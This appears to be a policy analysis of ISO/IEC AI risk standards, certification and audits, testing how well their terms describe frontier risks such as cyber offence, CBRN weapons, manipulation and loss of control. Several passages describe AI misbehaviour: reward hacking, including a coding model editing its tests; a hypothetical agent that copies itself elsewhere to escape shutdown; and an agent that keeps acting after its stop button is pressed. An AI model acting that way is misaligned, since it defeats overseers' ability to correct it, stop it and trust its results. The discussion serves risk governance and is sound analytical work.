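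The risk source "lack of transparency and explainability" covers two problems. Transparency concerns what an organization tells people about its system, including what the system can do and how its developers tested it. Explainability concerns whether anyone can express the important factors behind a decision in terms a human understands. If a bank's model turns down a loan application and nobody can find out why, the applicant has no stated reason to challenge and the bank can't check whether the model was right. Annex B also warns that too much openness can expose private data or help an attacker.

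Level of automation covers systems that act with little or no human involvement and, more specifically, the moment when a system hands control back to a person who may be distracted or short of time. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an SC 42 report published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of an automated car that slows down on an icy road. The driver, who hasn't noticed the ice and can't see why the car has slowed, takes over and adds to the danger.

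The annex's entry on machine learning deals mostly with data. A shop that trained its sales forecasts on in-store customers may order the wrong stock once most of them buy online. Poor data can also make a system unfair or unsafe, and the way a company collects data can break the law. Systems that keep learning after release may start to behave unexpectedly. The entry also contains the annex's explicit mention of attacks. If a company fails to secure its data collection, someone may tamper with the data, which engineers call data poisoning.

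System hardware issues include broken memory cells, radiation that briefly changes a stored value, slow networks, and the difficulty of moving a trained model to a machine with less processing power. For example, a model that recognizes visitors instantly in a data centre may take several seconds on a cheap doorbell camera, too long to identify a visitor before they leave.

System life cycle issues can arise at any stage from design to retirement. An inadequately tested update may make the system worse, or a developer may stop supporting a product that people still use. In the annex's example of reuse, software that finds faces in photos on a social network may work well enough there, but police who use it to identify suspects in surveillance footage need far more precision, and its mistakes have worse effects.

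Finally, technology readiness refers to how mature a technology is for a given use. An office that installs a new kind of voice assistant has little experience to draw on, so some of the risks are unknown. Mature technologies have a track record, but people can become complacent about them. Treating both as sources of risk is realistic, but it means the heading applies to every AI system.

### A complete risk statement

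To describe a risk, someone has to connect an objective and a source with an event. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for tumours in chest X-rays. The objective is safety. The source is machine learning, because the developer trained the tool on images from one type of scanner. A full statement of the risk might be: "Because the tool learned from one type of scanner, it could miss tumours after the hospital buys a different type, and some patients would start treatment too late."

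The hospital now needs to estimate the likelihood and the consequences. It takes 20,000 X-rays a year, of which 200 show a tumour. With the old scanner, the tool misses 5% of these, or ten, and the radiologists catch half of those, so five patients go home undiagnosed. With a new scanner, the tool would miss 15%, or 30, and if the radiologists still caught half, 15 patients would go home undiagnosed. There is a one in four chance that the hospital will replace the scanner at the start of next year.

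The hospital decided beforehand to accept at most eight missed tumours a year. The average over both possibilities is 7.5, just within the limit, but the year with the new scanner would bring 15, nearly twice the limit. Good risk criteria would specify which figure the limit applies to. A cautious hospital would apply it to the new-scanner figure, and its risk treatment might be to test the tool on several hundred images from any new scanner before relying on it.

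Level of automation, a second risk source in the annexes, can change the result. After months in which the tool is nearly always right, radiologists may look less carefully at the scans it clears and catch fewer than half of the tumours it misses. The tool may also miss more tumours in women if its training images came mostly from men, which is a risk to fairness, one of the objectives in the annexes. Seven sources and eleven objectives make 77 pairs. Many contain no real risk (a broken memory cell, for example, probably wouldn't affect fairness), but going through them is a decent way to find risks that a team would otherwise forget.

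### Failures, attackers and abilities

Annex B works well for the hospital because the danger there is that the tool will fail. Its seven headings mostly name properties of a system, its development, or its environment. None names a malicious actor or a capability that would be dangerous if misused.

A model can do well under all seven headings and still be dangerous to the public, as with the trustworthiness terms in ISO/IEC 22989. Better data, clearer explanations and more careful testing also make the model more useful to someone who wants help with a weapon. A developer that used the seven headings as its complete list of risk sources could record falling risk while the danger from misuse rose.

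One or two entries list as a risk something that can reduce the risk from frontier models. The annex counts the difficulty of moving a trained model to other hardware as a problem, which it is for a maker of doorbell cameras. But if someone steals a frontier model, that difficulty protects the public, because the thief needs many specialized chips to run it.

Technology readiness could be stretched to cover dangerous abilities, since new technologies carry unknown risks and an unexpected ability in virology is one of those. But an evaluator would find nothing in that heading to test for. The reuse of a system outside its original context comes closer to misuse, but the annex's example is of software that performs badly in its new role, whereas the worry about a terrorist using a chatbot is that it might perform well.

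The rest of the standard is broader than its list. The definition of a risk source is broad enough to include a criminal or a dangerous capability, because both can give rise to risk. In its normative guidance on principles, ISO/IEC advised organizations to look out for "emerging risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors". It also advised developers to track further uses of their systems, and to record the limitation where contracts or intellectual property rights make this difficult. Developers can track almost none of the further uses of a model that anyone can download.

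So a developer that works through Annex B as a checklist may not look for misuse, even though following the main text carefully should lead it to do so. Using the annex this way is probably common, because a list of seven headings is easier to use than a sentence about actors in a table of principles.

### The same factors in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with whether safety functions, such as the emergency stop on a factory robot, work when needed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), concerns AI in such functions. It includes both meanings of risk, then uses the harm sense throughout. Its Clause 8 covers mostly the same topics as Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894.

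A third list comes from the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) proposes eight sources of risk. The table shows the three lists side by side.

| Topic | ISO/IEC 23894, Annex B | ISO/IEC TR 5469, clause 8 | Steimers and Schneider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Complexity of environment | Issues related to environments | Complexity of the intended task and usage environment |
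| Openness | Lack of transparency and explainability | Degree of transparency and explainability | Degree of transparency and explainability |
| Automation | Level of automation | Level of automation and control | Degree of automation and control |
| Machine learning | Risk sources related to machine learning | No main heading | No heading |
| Hardware | System hardware issues | AI hardware issues | System hardware |
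| Life cycle | System life cycle issues | No main heading | No heading |
| Maturity | Technology readiness | Maturity of the technology | Technological maturity |
| Attacks | No heading, but an example under machine learning | Resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs | Security |
| Fairness and privacy | Objectives in Annex A | No main heading | Two separate headings |

The biggest difference for frontier AI is in the row on attacks. TR 5469 has a separate heading for malicious inputs and describes, for instance, stickers that make a vision system misread an object. It also advises designers to analyse who the possible attackers and victims are, which is the beginning of a threat model. In some cases it allows designers to leave out protection if the attackers and victims are the same people, which is reasonable for a machine whose operator could hurt only himself.

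The attacker in TR 5469 wants the AI to give a wrong answer, unlike a person who asks a chatbot for accurate help with a nerve agent. The report does mention "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a standard phrase in safety engineering, in its account of risk assessment. But engineers usually use the phrase for cases like a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam, and a company would have to decide for itself that it also covers deliberate crime.

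TR 5469 also has an entry on reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In its example, a camera system earns rewards for detecting people, so it follows the same people around and may miss an emergency elsewhere. The coding model that edits its tests has the same problem. The entry gives developers an ISO/IEC source for one form of misalignment, which the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 lacks, but it is a subheading under environments, where few people would think to look.

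The three lists are so alike that they probably have a common origin, but there is little documentary evidence for one. DIN, the German standards body, includes TR 5469 among the documents ISO/IEC 23894 refers to. But a reference doesn't show that one list came from the other. ISO/IEC also published TR 5469 eleven months after the standard, so Annex B could have drawn only on an earlier version. Clause 8 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes itself as a literature review.

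The wording is better evidence. The camera example appears in Steimers and Schneider's paper in almost the same words as in TR 5469. The paper and Annex B share a catalogue of hardware faults that includes drifting oscillators and "parasitic oscillations", as well as the idea of moving face recognition from social networks to a more demanding setting. Steimers and Schneider also compared their list with the then-current work of SC 42's Working Group 3, which DIN's catalogue entry lists as responsible for ISO/IEC 23894. Similarities this close are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the paper appeared in March 2022, when drafts of the standard were already in circulation, and Steimers and Schneider don't claim that either ISO/IEC list came from it, so the paper could have drawn on the ISO/IEC texts or they could have drawn on the paper.

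If the lists do share an origin in workplace safety, that would help explain what is on them. Steimers and Schneider checked their list of risk sources against fatal accidents, including crashes of automated vehicles, and asked whether a risk assessment based on the list would have caught the technical faults. They found that hardware was missing and added it. The test was sensible and improved the list, but it could reveal only the kinds of risk source behind those accidents, none of which involved someone using a working AI system to attack other people.

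Such a list can easily change, as the security heading shows. *Sources of Risk and Design Principles of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Steimers and Bömer, 2021) did not consider security. The 2022 paper noted this omission and added the subject. It also warned that its own taxonomy might be incomplete, because new accidents or methods might reveal further sources.

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar list of objectives and risk sources. The contents page of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition, marks the annex as informative and gives it about three pages. Annexes A and B, which contain the controls and the guidance on implementing them, are normative. A company seeking certification can therefore draw up its own list of risk sources, including attackers and dangerous capabilities,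 and no auditor could object just because it differs from Annex C.

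## The controls of ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

A company can draw up its own list of risk sources, but an auditor can still object on many other grounds. As a management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to have certain processes, follow them, keep records and correct problems, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

For comparison, a food safety rule might require a restaurant owner to keep the fridge below 5°C. A management system standard would instead require the owner to choose a maximum temperature, put someone in charge of checking it, keep a log and act when the fridge gets too warm. An owner who chose 4°C and another who chose 12°C could both conform, unless food law prohibited 12°C.

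The main text of ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 4 to 10, follows a template that ISO uses for all its management system standards. One sentence in clause 4.1, which probably comes from the template, requires every organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. This shows that a management system standard can require every company to consider a particular global danger, but no clause requires them to consider weapons or loss of control.

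### Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment

Clause 6, on planning, requires much of what ISO/IEC 23894 only recommends. The organization must set risk criteria, though the standard gives no figure for the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The organization's risk assessment process must produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. It must also consider consequences for the organization, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", estimate a realistic likelihood.

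Clause 3.7 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", dropping the words "on objectives" from the definition in ISO/IEC 22989. A note to clause 6.1.1 adds that an organization should first adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and mentions the definition in Guide 51 as an option. A frontier developer can therefore define risk in terms of harm, as Guide 51 does, and still get a certificate. This removes one objection to the ISO vocabulary, but two certified companies can then use the word "risk" to mean different things.

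The next step is risk treatment. The organization decides which measures it needs and compares them with the reference controls in Annex A to check that it has left nothing out. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

Clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of how an AI system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. This goes further than ISO/IEC 23894, which is only guidance and has no heading for misuse in its list of risk sources. A chatbot developer would struggle to argue that biological misuse is unforeseeable when its competitors publish frameworks about it. But the developer only has to "consider" the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on carrying out impact assessments.

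Clause 8 requires the organization to carry out the plans, check that its treatments work and keep the results of every assessment. It must repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals. Significant changes also require a new risk assessment when they "are proposed or occur", but a new impact assessment only when they "are proposed to occur". Suppose customers discover, three months after a release, that a model becomes far better at virology once they connect it to laboratory software. Nobody proposed that change, so under a literal reading the company must do a new risk assessment but can leave the impact assessment until the next scheduled one. The difference is probably a drafting slip, and a sensible company would do both assessments.

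### The 38 reference controls

Annex A lists the reference controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10.

| Group | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy, fitting it to other policies and reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Assigning roles and letting people report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documenting data, tools, computing and staff |
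| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals, groups and societies |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, documentation and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Managing data, including its quality and origin |
| A.8 Information | 4 | Informing users and others, and receiving reports of harm |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use and intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Dividing responsibilities and dealing with suppliers and customers |

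The annex lists 38 controls, based on a count of the rows in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition. Some secondary sources give other totals. GSDC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer*, from a training organization, gives 37. The compliance company Bastion gives 39 "across 10 areas" but names only nine. The ten areas may be the annex's ten control objectives, which fall into nine groups because group A.6 has two. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the ISO text without modification in March 2026, so the total is the same in Europe.

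A company does not have to use all 38 controls. It records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. For example, a company that only uses other firms' models might leave out some development controls. A company can also add its own controls. A frontier developer could add one that forbids releasing any model above a capability threshold until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards.

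Annex B explains how to put each control into practice. Although it is normative, its provisions use "should", and a company doesn't have to explain in its Statement of Applicability why it ignored them. This matters for severe risks because much of the detail about misuse, model theft and human oversight is in Annex B.

### Six controls closest to severe risk

Control A.5.5 requires an organization to assess and document the potential impacts of its AI systems on society throughout their life cycle. The examples in Annex B include greenhouse gas emissions, employment, elections and national security. The annex also advises organizations to analyse "how actors can misuse AI systems", but it doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. The organization decides which impacts to study and how thoroughly. A developer could write forty pages about its data centres' electricity use and one paragraph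 about weapons, and an auditor who found this inadequate would have to base the objection on the clause on foreseeable misuse.

The control on verification and validation, A.6.2.4, requires an organization to define how it will test a system and the criteria it will use. Most of the criteria suggested in Annex B are minimum standards of performance, such as an acceptable error rate. Tests for dangerous capabilities need a maximum instead, because a developer wants its model to do badly at tasks such as helping someone make a pathogen. A company could set one, for example by deciding that a model must not raise beginners' success rate on a laboratory task from 10% to more than 15%. Under the next control, A.6.2.5, it could make this limit a condition of deployment. But if a system fails its tests, Annex B advises the company only to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which might mean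 holding back the model or changing the description of its intended use.

Control A.6.2.6 calls for monitoring, repairs, updates and support after release. Annex B focuses on errors and declining performance, though it also advises organizations to consider unanticipated uses and identify threats such as model theft. A developer could satisfy the control with a system that detects customers asking for help with nerve agents, but a dashboard of response times and failed requests would probably also suffice if the developer's risk assessment had not identified a need for more.

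Under A.8.4, an organization must plan how to tell its system's users about incidents. That works for a data breach or a faulty medical tool, since the users are the people who need the warning. But if someone uses a model to plan an attack, the user is the attacker, and the people who need to know are the police, the likely victims and perhaps other developers. Control A.8.5 covers other interested parties, but it only requires the organization to determine and document its obligations to inform them. The deadlines and the list of authorities have to come from a law or contract.

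Control A.9.4 looks like the strictest of the six. It states that the organization "shall ensure" that people use the AI system according to its intended uses, which no developer with millions of customers could guarantee. The drafters probably meant a company's own use of a system, since the stated objective of group A.9 is that the organization itself uses AI responsibly. Read that way, the control still matters for a frontier developer, whose staff may work with a model months before the public can, but it does little about misuse by customers.

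Under control A.10.3, which covers suppliers, an organization sets up a process to ensure that the services and materials it buys fit its approach to responsible AI. If a supplier's model performs badly or has unacceptable effects, Annex B advises the organization to require corrective action. Frontier developers are often the supplier, so this control may influence them most when their customers apply it. A bank that buys access to a model could ask for its test results and threaten to switch suppliers. But the bank would mainly ask about risks to itself, and the victims of a pandemic that the model helped cause would have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

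### Three meanings of "control"

In ISO/IEC 42001, a control is a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", such as a policy, a device or a process. ISO/IEC 22989 instead uses "control" to mean a purposeful action. In AI safety, the word often means people's ability to stop or correct an AI system even when it resists.

An emergency stop button for an AI agent is a control under ISO/IEC 42001, and pressing it is control under ISO/IEC 22989. But if the agent keeps acting after the button is pressed, the operator has no control in the AI safety sense. According to a note in ISO/IEC 42001, controls may not always have the intended effect.

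Both ISO meanings of "control" apply within ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard adopts the terms in ISO/IEC 22989 and adds its own. It labels its own definition "risk" to distinguish the two. However, in the definition of the Statement of Applicability, the cross-reference for "controls" mistakenly leads to the entry on information security.

Because of this ambiguity, a public statement such as "We have implemented all 38 controls" could easily sound like a claim that the company can keep its model under control. Most of the 38 concern policies, documents and procedures. Annex B does mention controllability as something to consider during development, and it suggests human reviewers with authority to override a system's decisions. But reviewers with that authority may be unable to use it when a model acts too fast or works around them. Developers could avoid this confusion by writing "safeguards"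 for measures and "human control" for power over the model.

### What an auditor checks

An organization can claim on its own to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate comes from a certification body, which audits the organization and charges it a fee. ISO (2025) published the rules for these bodies in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems.

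Auditors review an organization's documents and risk assessment, check whether it has put its processes into practice, and write a report. For a frontier developer, they might read the procedure for approving a release, choose a few recent releases, and ask for the test results and the manager's approval for each. They return for surveillance audits. The standard doesn't require them to repeat the developer's model tests.

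To keep these audits independent, ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from advising its clients on AI management or risk management, carrying out their internal audits or outsourcing the certification work. Before the audit, the body must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors can't do their job without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. The certification body decides whether the material is needed, so two bodies could disagree about the same confidential test results.

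An auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the responsible part of the management system. It must also know ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005. For two years after publication, people can use experience of three information security audits, instead of three AI audits, to qualify as team leaders.

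These criteria suit an audit of procedures. They do not include knowledge of virology, cyberattacks or tests for dangerous capabilities. The certification body must also define the expertise its team needs for each client, and it could decide that auditing a frontier developer requires a biosecurity specialist. However, the examples of technical areas in ISO/IEC 42006 are fields such as image recognition and uses such as fraud detection, so a body that follows them might not think to include one.

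### Which developers have certificates

*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's certification on 18 December 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced its own on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to be certified. Anthropic was certified by Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Both certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, so the original audits could not have followed its rules on auditors' AI experience, though later audits can.

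A certificate covers only the scope the organization has chosen. The standard defines "organization" as the part of a larger body that is within the scope, and "top management" as the people who run that part. A company could therefore seek certification for its cloud business and leave out its research laboratory.

The published scopes vary a good deal. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. It does not list Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, so readers can't assume the certificate covers training decisions. Microsoft names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and has also announced certification for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models. IBM obtained a certificate for its open Granite models.

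OpenAI gives the broadest description of scope. Its *Security & privacy* page says the management system covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" in its roles as AI producer and provider. The page displays a certification badge but doesn't name the certifier or give a date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table that shows which audit programmes cover each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic's announcement says the certificate covers "our AI management system" and directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate.

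Referring to ISO/IEC 42001 is a weaker step than certification because it requires no audit. xAI (2026), for example, refers to the standard in its safety framework.

### Certification and catastrophic risk

A certificate doesn't show that a developer has its catastrophic risks under control. Anthropic's announcement describes its certificate as "independent validation" that the company has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. The stronger claim that the remaining risk is low enough for the public would need evidence that the audit doesn't collect.

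Two developers with equally capable models might each estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that their model will contribute to a disaster with mass casualties. If the first developer's risk criteria allow at most 1 in a million, it has to add safeguards or hold back the model. If the second developer's criteria allow up to 1 in 1,000, it can release the model straight away. Both have set criteria, assessed the risk against them and obtained a manager's approval. Both could therefore receive a certificate, even though the second developer's limit is a thousand times higher.

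An auditor could challenge the second developer if its limit contradicted a law or its own AI policy. Otherwise, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure for the auditor to compare the limit with. Google Cloud similarly states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

A comparison with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide, points to the same gap. The framework calls for organizations to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within their tolerance. A NIST crosswalk matches this item with four parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, on risk assessment, testing, monitoring and event logs. An organization could do all four and find that its system is unsafe.

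Certification bodies sometimes state these limits bluntly. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality management system, under ISO 9001, includes a disclaimer that it gives no assurance about the company's performance, on the grounds that such assessments rely on samples. ISO 9001 is a different standard, but auditors check AI management systems under the same general rules. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires every AI certificate to state that it doesn't authorize the labelling of products, so a developer should not use one to advertise a model as "certified safe".

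Defenders of certification can reply that this asks too much of it. Its purpose is to make accountability and documentation checkable, and both are important for severe risks. Someone in management has to accept the remaining risk, and the company has to keep the assessment behind that decision. If a disaster followed, investigators could find out what the company had known. Control A.3.3 also calls for a process through which people can report concerns, such as an engineer who thinks a release is unsafe, and Annex B recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals.

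The case for certification is strongest when a developer makes its safety framework part of the management system. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check whether the system meets the organization's own requirements as well as the standard's. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test on a minor update to meet a deadline. If the promise is within the certified system, an auditor who samples that update will find no test report. The company must then correct the problem, look for its cause and check whether it has skipped other tests. Without an audit, the public would probably have only the company's word that it kept its promise. An auditor would be less able to judge whether a test was any good than to notice that it was missing.

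Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has done this. Anthropic's announcement mentions its Responsible Scaling Policy as earlier work that the certification builds on, but doesn't make clear whether the auditors examined it. The standard requires a company to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the company can keep its Statement of Applicability private. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the Statement it is based on, so a regulator knows which document to ask for. A developer that wanted its certificate to count as evidence about catastrophic risk could publish the Statement, with its capability thresholds and safeguards listed among the controls.

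## Testing the standards' terms on four catastrophic risks

A developer has to describe the risks its safeguards treat before it can list those safeguards in a Statement of Applicability. One way to test whether the ISO/IEC terms are good enough for this is to use them to describe some risks that developers and regulators already track.

This section tests the standards' terms on four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, in which someone uses AI to distort what large numbers of people believe or do; and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists all four as systemic risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) includes cyber offence, CBRN weapons and autonomous behaviour,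 which overlaps with loss of control, in its areas of consensus, but not manipulation.

### How the test works

The test follows the chain in ISO/IEC 23894, from risk source to event, consequence, likelihood and treatment. This section uses "safeguards" for the controls that make up the treatment. Because risk sources can act in combination, the test splits the source into who or what acts and which ability of the model makes the harm possible. That gives six links for each of the four risks, or 24 in all.

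Each link gets one of three marks:

- **Named**: a definition, heading, control or example in the three standards refers to the thing specifically.
- **General**: nothing refers to it specifically, but a broader term covers it without changing the meaning.
- **None**: the nearest term means something else.

Neither the name of the link nor a synonym such as "hazard" counts as a term. Otherwise an analyst could write "risk source" in every box about sources and conclude that the standards pass. Terms that the three standards adopt from ISO 31000 and Guide 73 do count. We consider other SC 42 documents later, to see which marks they would change.

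The marks are the author's judgement, and another reader would probably change a few. Where two marks seemed defensible, the author gave the standards the better one.

### The four scenarios

In the cyber scenario, a criminal group with modest skills uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in the software of several water utilities, then cuts off the supply to a few million people. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the advice about actors who misuse AI covers the group, and "foreseeable misuse" covers the attack. Both phrases are general enough to apply equally to a student who cheats in an exam. There is no term for the model's ability to find the weaknesses. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions AI and cyberattacks together only where AI helps defenders predict and prevent attacks, although the same skill also helps attackers.

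Criminals attacked utilities before frontier models existed, so a percentage alone doesn't adequately describe the likelihood. Developers also need to know how much their model adds to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, and 2% would succeed without the model and 3% with it. There would be one successful attack a year without the model and 1.5 with it, so the model would add one every two years.

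Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 23894 comes close to this idea when it mentions "changes in the likelihood of existing risks", but it doesn't specify a baseline for measuring those changes. Elsewhere the standard suggests comparing an AI system with the system it replaces, but a model that helps a criminal replaces nothing in the developer's business. The choice of baseline can change the answer a lot. The Frontier Model Forum warns that "risk creep" may result if each developer counts only the risk its own model adds to that of models already available. For example, five releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise the groups' success rate from 2% to 3%, and no developer would have reported more than a fifth of the increase.

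In the CBRN scenario, someone with a little scientific training wants to make a biological weapon, a model supplies the specialist knowledge they lack, and thousands of people die. The standards' terms get the same marks here as for cyber offence. ISO/IEC 42001 does mention "death or injury to humans", but in a sentence about malfunctions, with self-driving cars as an example. It has no word for scale, so an accident that kills one person and a pandemic get the same description. A developer could fix this fairly easily by writing figures into its risk criteria, as Britain's National Risk Register does. The Register, which the Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The main safeguard, holding back a model that fails its tests, fits under the standard's "release criteria", but that term is broad enough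 that it would also cover routine quality checks, such as one for spelling mistakes.

The standards do better on manipulation. In this scenario, political operatives use a model to hold personal conversations with hundreds of thousands of voters, through accounts that seem to belong to their neighbours. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 notes that people have used AI to influence elections and to create misinformation such as deepfakes, and that this can lead to "political and social unrest". This covers both the event and the consequence. The annex also includes a safeguard, which is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system or that AI made an image. The operatives would leave the notice off, but a developer could build one into its product. The ability to persuade gets only a general mark, because a model can produce misinformation that nobody believes, and it can also change people's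 minds using only true statements.

In one loss-of-control scenario, a company gives an AI agent wide access to its servers to speed up research. During training the agent has learned a goal that nobody intended, and when engineers try to shut it down, it copies itself to rented computers elsewhere. ISO/IEC 22989 has a term for the ability involved, autonomy, whose strict definition covers a system that can change its own goal without outside control. ISO/IEC 42001 provides terms for the safeguards, suggesting reviewers with authority to override the system, a plan for rolling it back, and a way to turn off its features.

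The unintended goal is harder to classify. It gets a general mark because "flaws in design" appears among the examples of life cycle issues. That mark is generous, since engineers could review the agent's design and find nothing wrong with it. The likelihood is also hard to express because there are no past cases to count. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 defines uncertainty as a lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood, and that definition does fit this case.

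| Link | Cyber offence | CBRN weapons | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | General: actors who misuse AI | General: actors who misuse AI | General: actors who misuse AI | General: flaws in design |
| Ability of the model | None (nearest: performance) | None (nearest: performance) | General: influencing elections | Named: autonomy |
| Event | General: foreseeable misuse | General: foreseeable misuse | Named: election influence, misinformation | General: lack of controllability |
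| Consequence | General: effects on societies | General: death or injury | Named: political and social unrest | General: effects on societies |
| Likelihood | General: change in an existing risk | General: change in an existing risk | General: change in an existing risk | General: uncertainty |
| Safeguard | General: monitoring | General: release criteria | Named: notice that AI is involved | Named: human override |

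The standards name five links, cover 17 only in general terms and have no usable term for two. A stricter reader might find no usable term for the agent's unintended goal and count the notice about AI as covered only in general terms, which would change the totals to four, 17 and three.

Developers largely agree on cyber offence and CBRN weapons, but these risks have no named links. Manipulation has three, although it is not among the Forum's areas of consensus.

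### Where the gaps come from

The list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894 has no heading for malicious users. ISO/IEC 42001 advises organizations to consider how people could misuse AI to harm society, but it gives the example of systems that prevent access to loans, grants and insurance, a harm that a bank could cause without anyone intending it.

Another passage in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a supplier can treat a risk by giving its customer the information needed to deal with it. This works for a clinic that needs to know a diagnostic tool isn't valid for children, but not if the customer is the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts frontier AI with aviation, where risk management mostly aims to prevent unintentional failures. The ISO/IEC texts are closer to aviation in this respect.

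The table has two empty boxes because the standards focus on performance, where a higher score counts as better. Suppose a new model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about laboratory problems in virology, and its predecessor answered 50%. That is an improvement in performance, but under a safety framework it might be the reason to stop the release.

The new model also has no fault that engineers could repair, as they could a faulty sensor. The Forum points out that the same abilities that advance drug discovery could also make biological weapons easier to develop.

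The standards also assume that a system has a particular use. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to determine its risks according to the system's domain, application context and intended use, and ISO/IEC 23894 recommends "narrowly scoped" processes for individual projects. This approach suits a hospital's tumour detector but is harder to apply to a frontier model, whose intended use is more or less whatever its customers choose.

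If a tutoring company, a law firm and a travel agency all build products on the same model, each can assess its own product and reasonably conclude that biological weapons are out of scope. Only the model's developer can assess the ability underlying all three products. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 helps a little by allowing an organization to assess its systems in groups, but it still refers to the uses of each system or group.

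A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 can miss harm to outsiders because of the order of its steps. Under clause 6.1.2, an organization first identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". It then assesses what would happen to the organization, individuals and societies if those risks materialized. The organization therefore considers effects on the public only for risks it has already linked to its objectives. A developer whose AI objectives were accuracy, speed and customer satisfaction could leave out a pandemic at the first step and so never estimate how many people would die.

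The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 offers another way to identify the risk, because it starts from consequences for people and societies. ISO/IEC 23894 also recognizes that the people affected may be more numerous than an organization foresaw and "can extend to other parts of a society". A careful company would therefore probably catch the omission. But ISO/IEC 23894 also refers to the risks "to which they are exposed", where "they" means organizations, and a less careful company could consider only the risks to itself.

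### Loss of control in ISO/IEC TS 8200 and in research

ISO/IEC TS 8200, SC 42's specification on controllability, supplies some of what the three standards lack. It defines a controller as an "authorized" person or other external agent, so a thief who can steer a stolen model doesn't count as one. It also requires a controllable system to show the controller its state, for example through internal parameters or observable behaviour, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

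Under TS 8200, a system is in an "out of control state" if it "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Possible reasons include a communication failure, a shortage of resources and a security problem. The term covers the research agent's escape, so adding TS 8200 to the test would raise the number of named links from five to six.

Frontier models are built with deep learning, and TS 8200 notes that developers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". Another note classes uncertain states as unsafe. Together, these notes suggest that no developer could show its model to be free of unsafe states. Under TS 8200, a system can also be in an unsafe state while it operates as specified. This would apply to a chatbot that gives accurate help with a weapon, although the specification's own example is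 the reverse, a loan system that wrongly blocks an application but is still safe.

In a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers and governments define loss of control and found no agreed definition. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describes systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the EU's code of practice does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Definitions from other industries did not help, since in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorized access to personal data.

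This partly excuses SC 42, which could hardly have adopted a definition that researchers had not agreed on. But the lack of one has practical effects. Stix and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, already requires developers to report loss of control as a critical safety incident.

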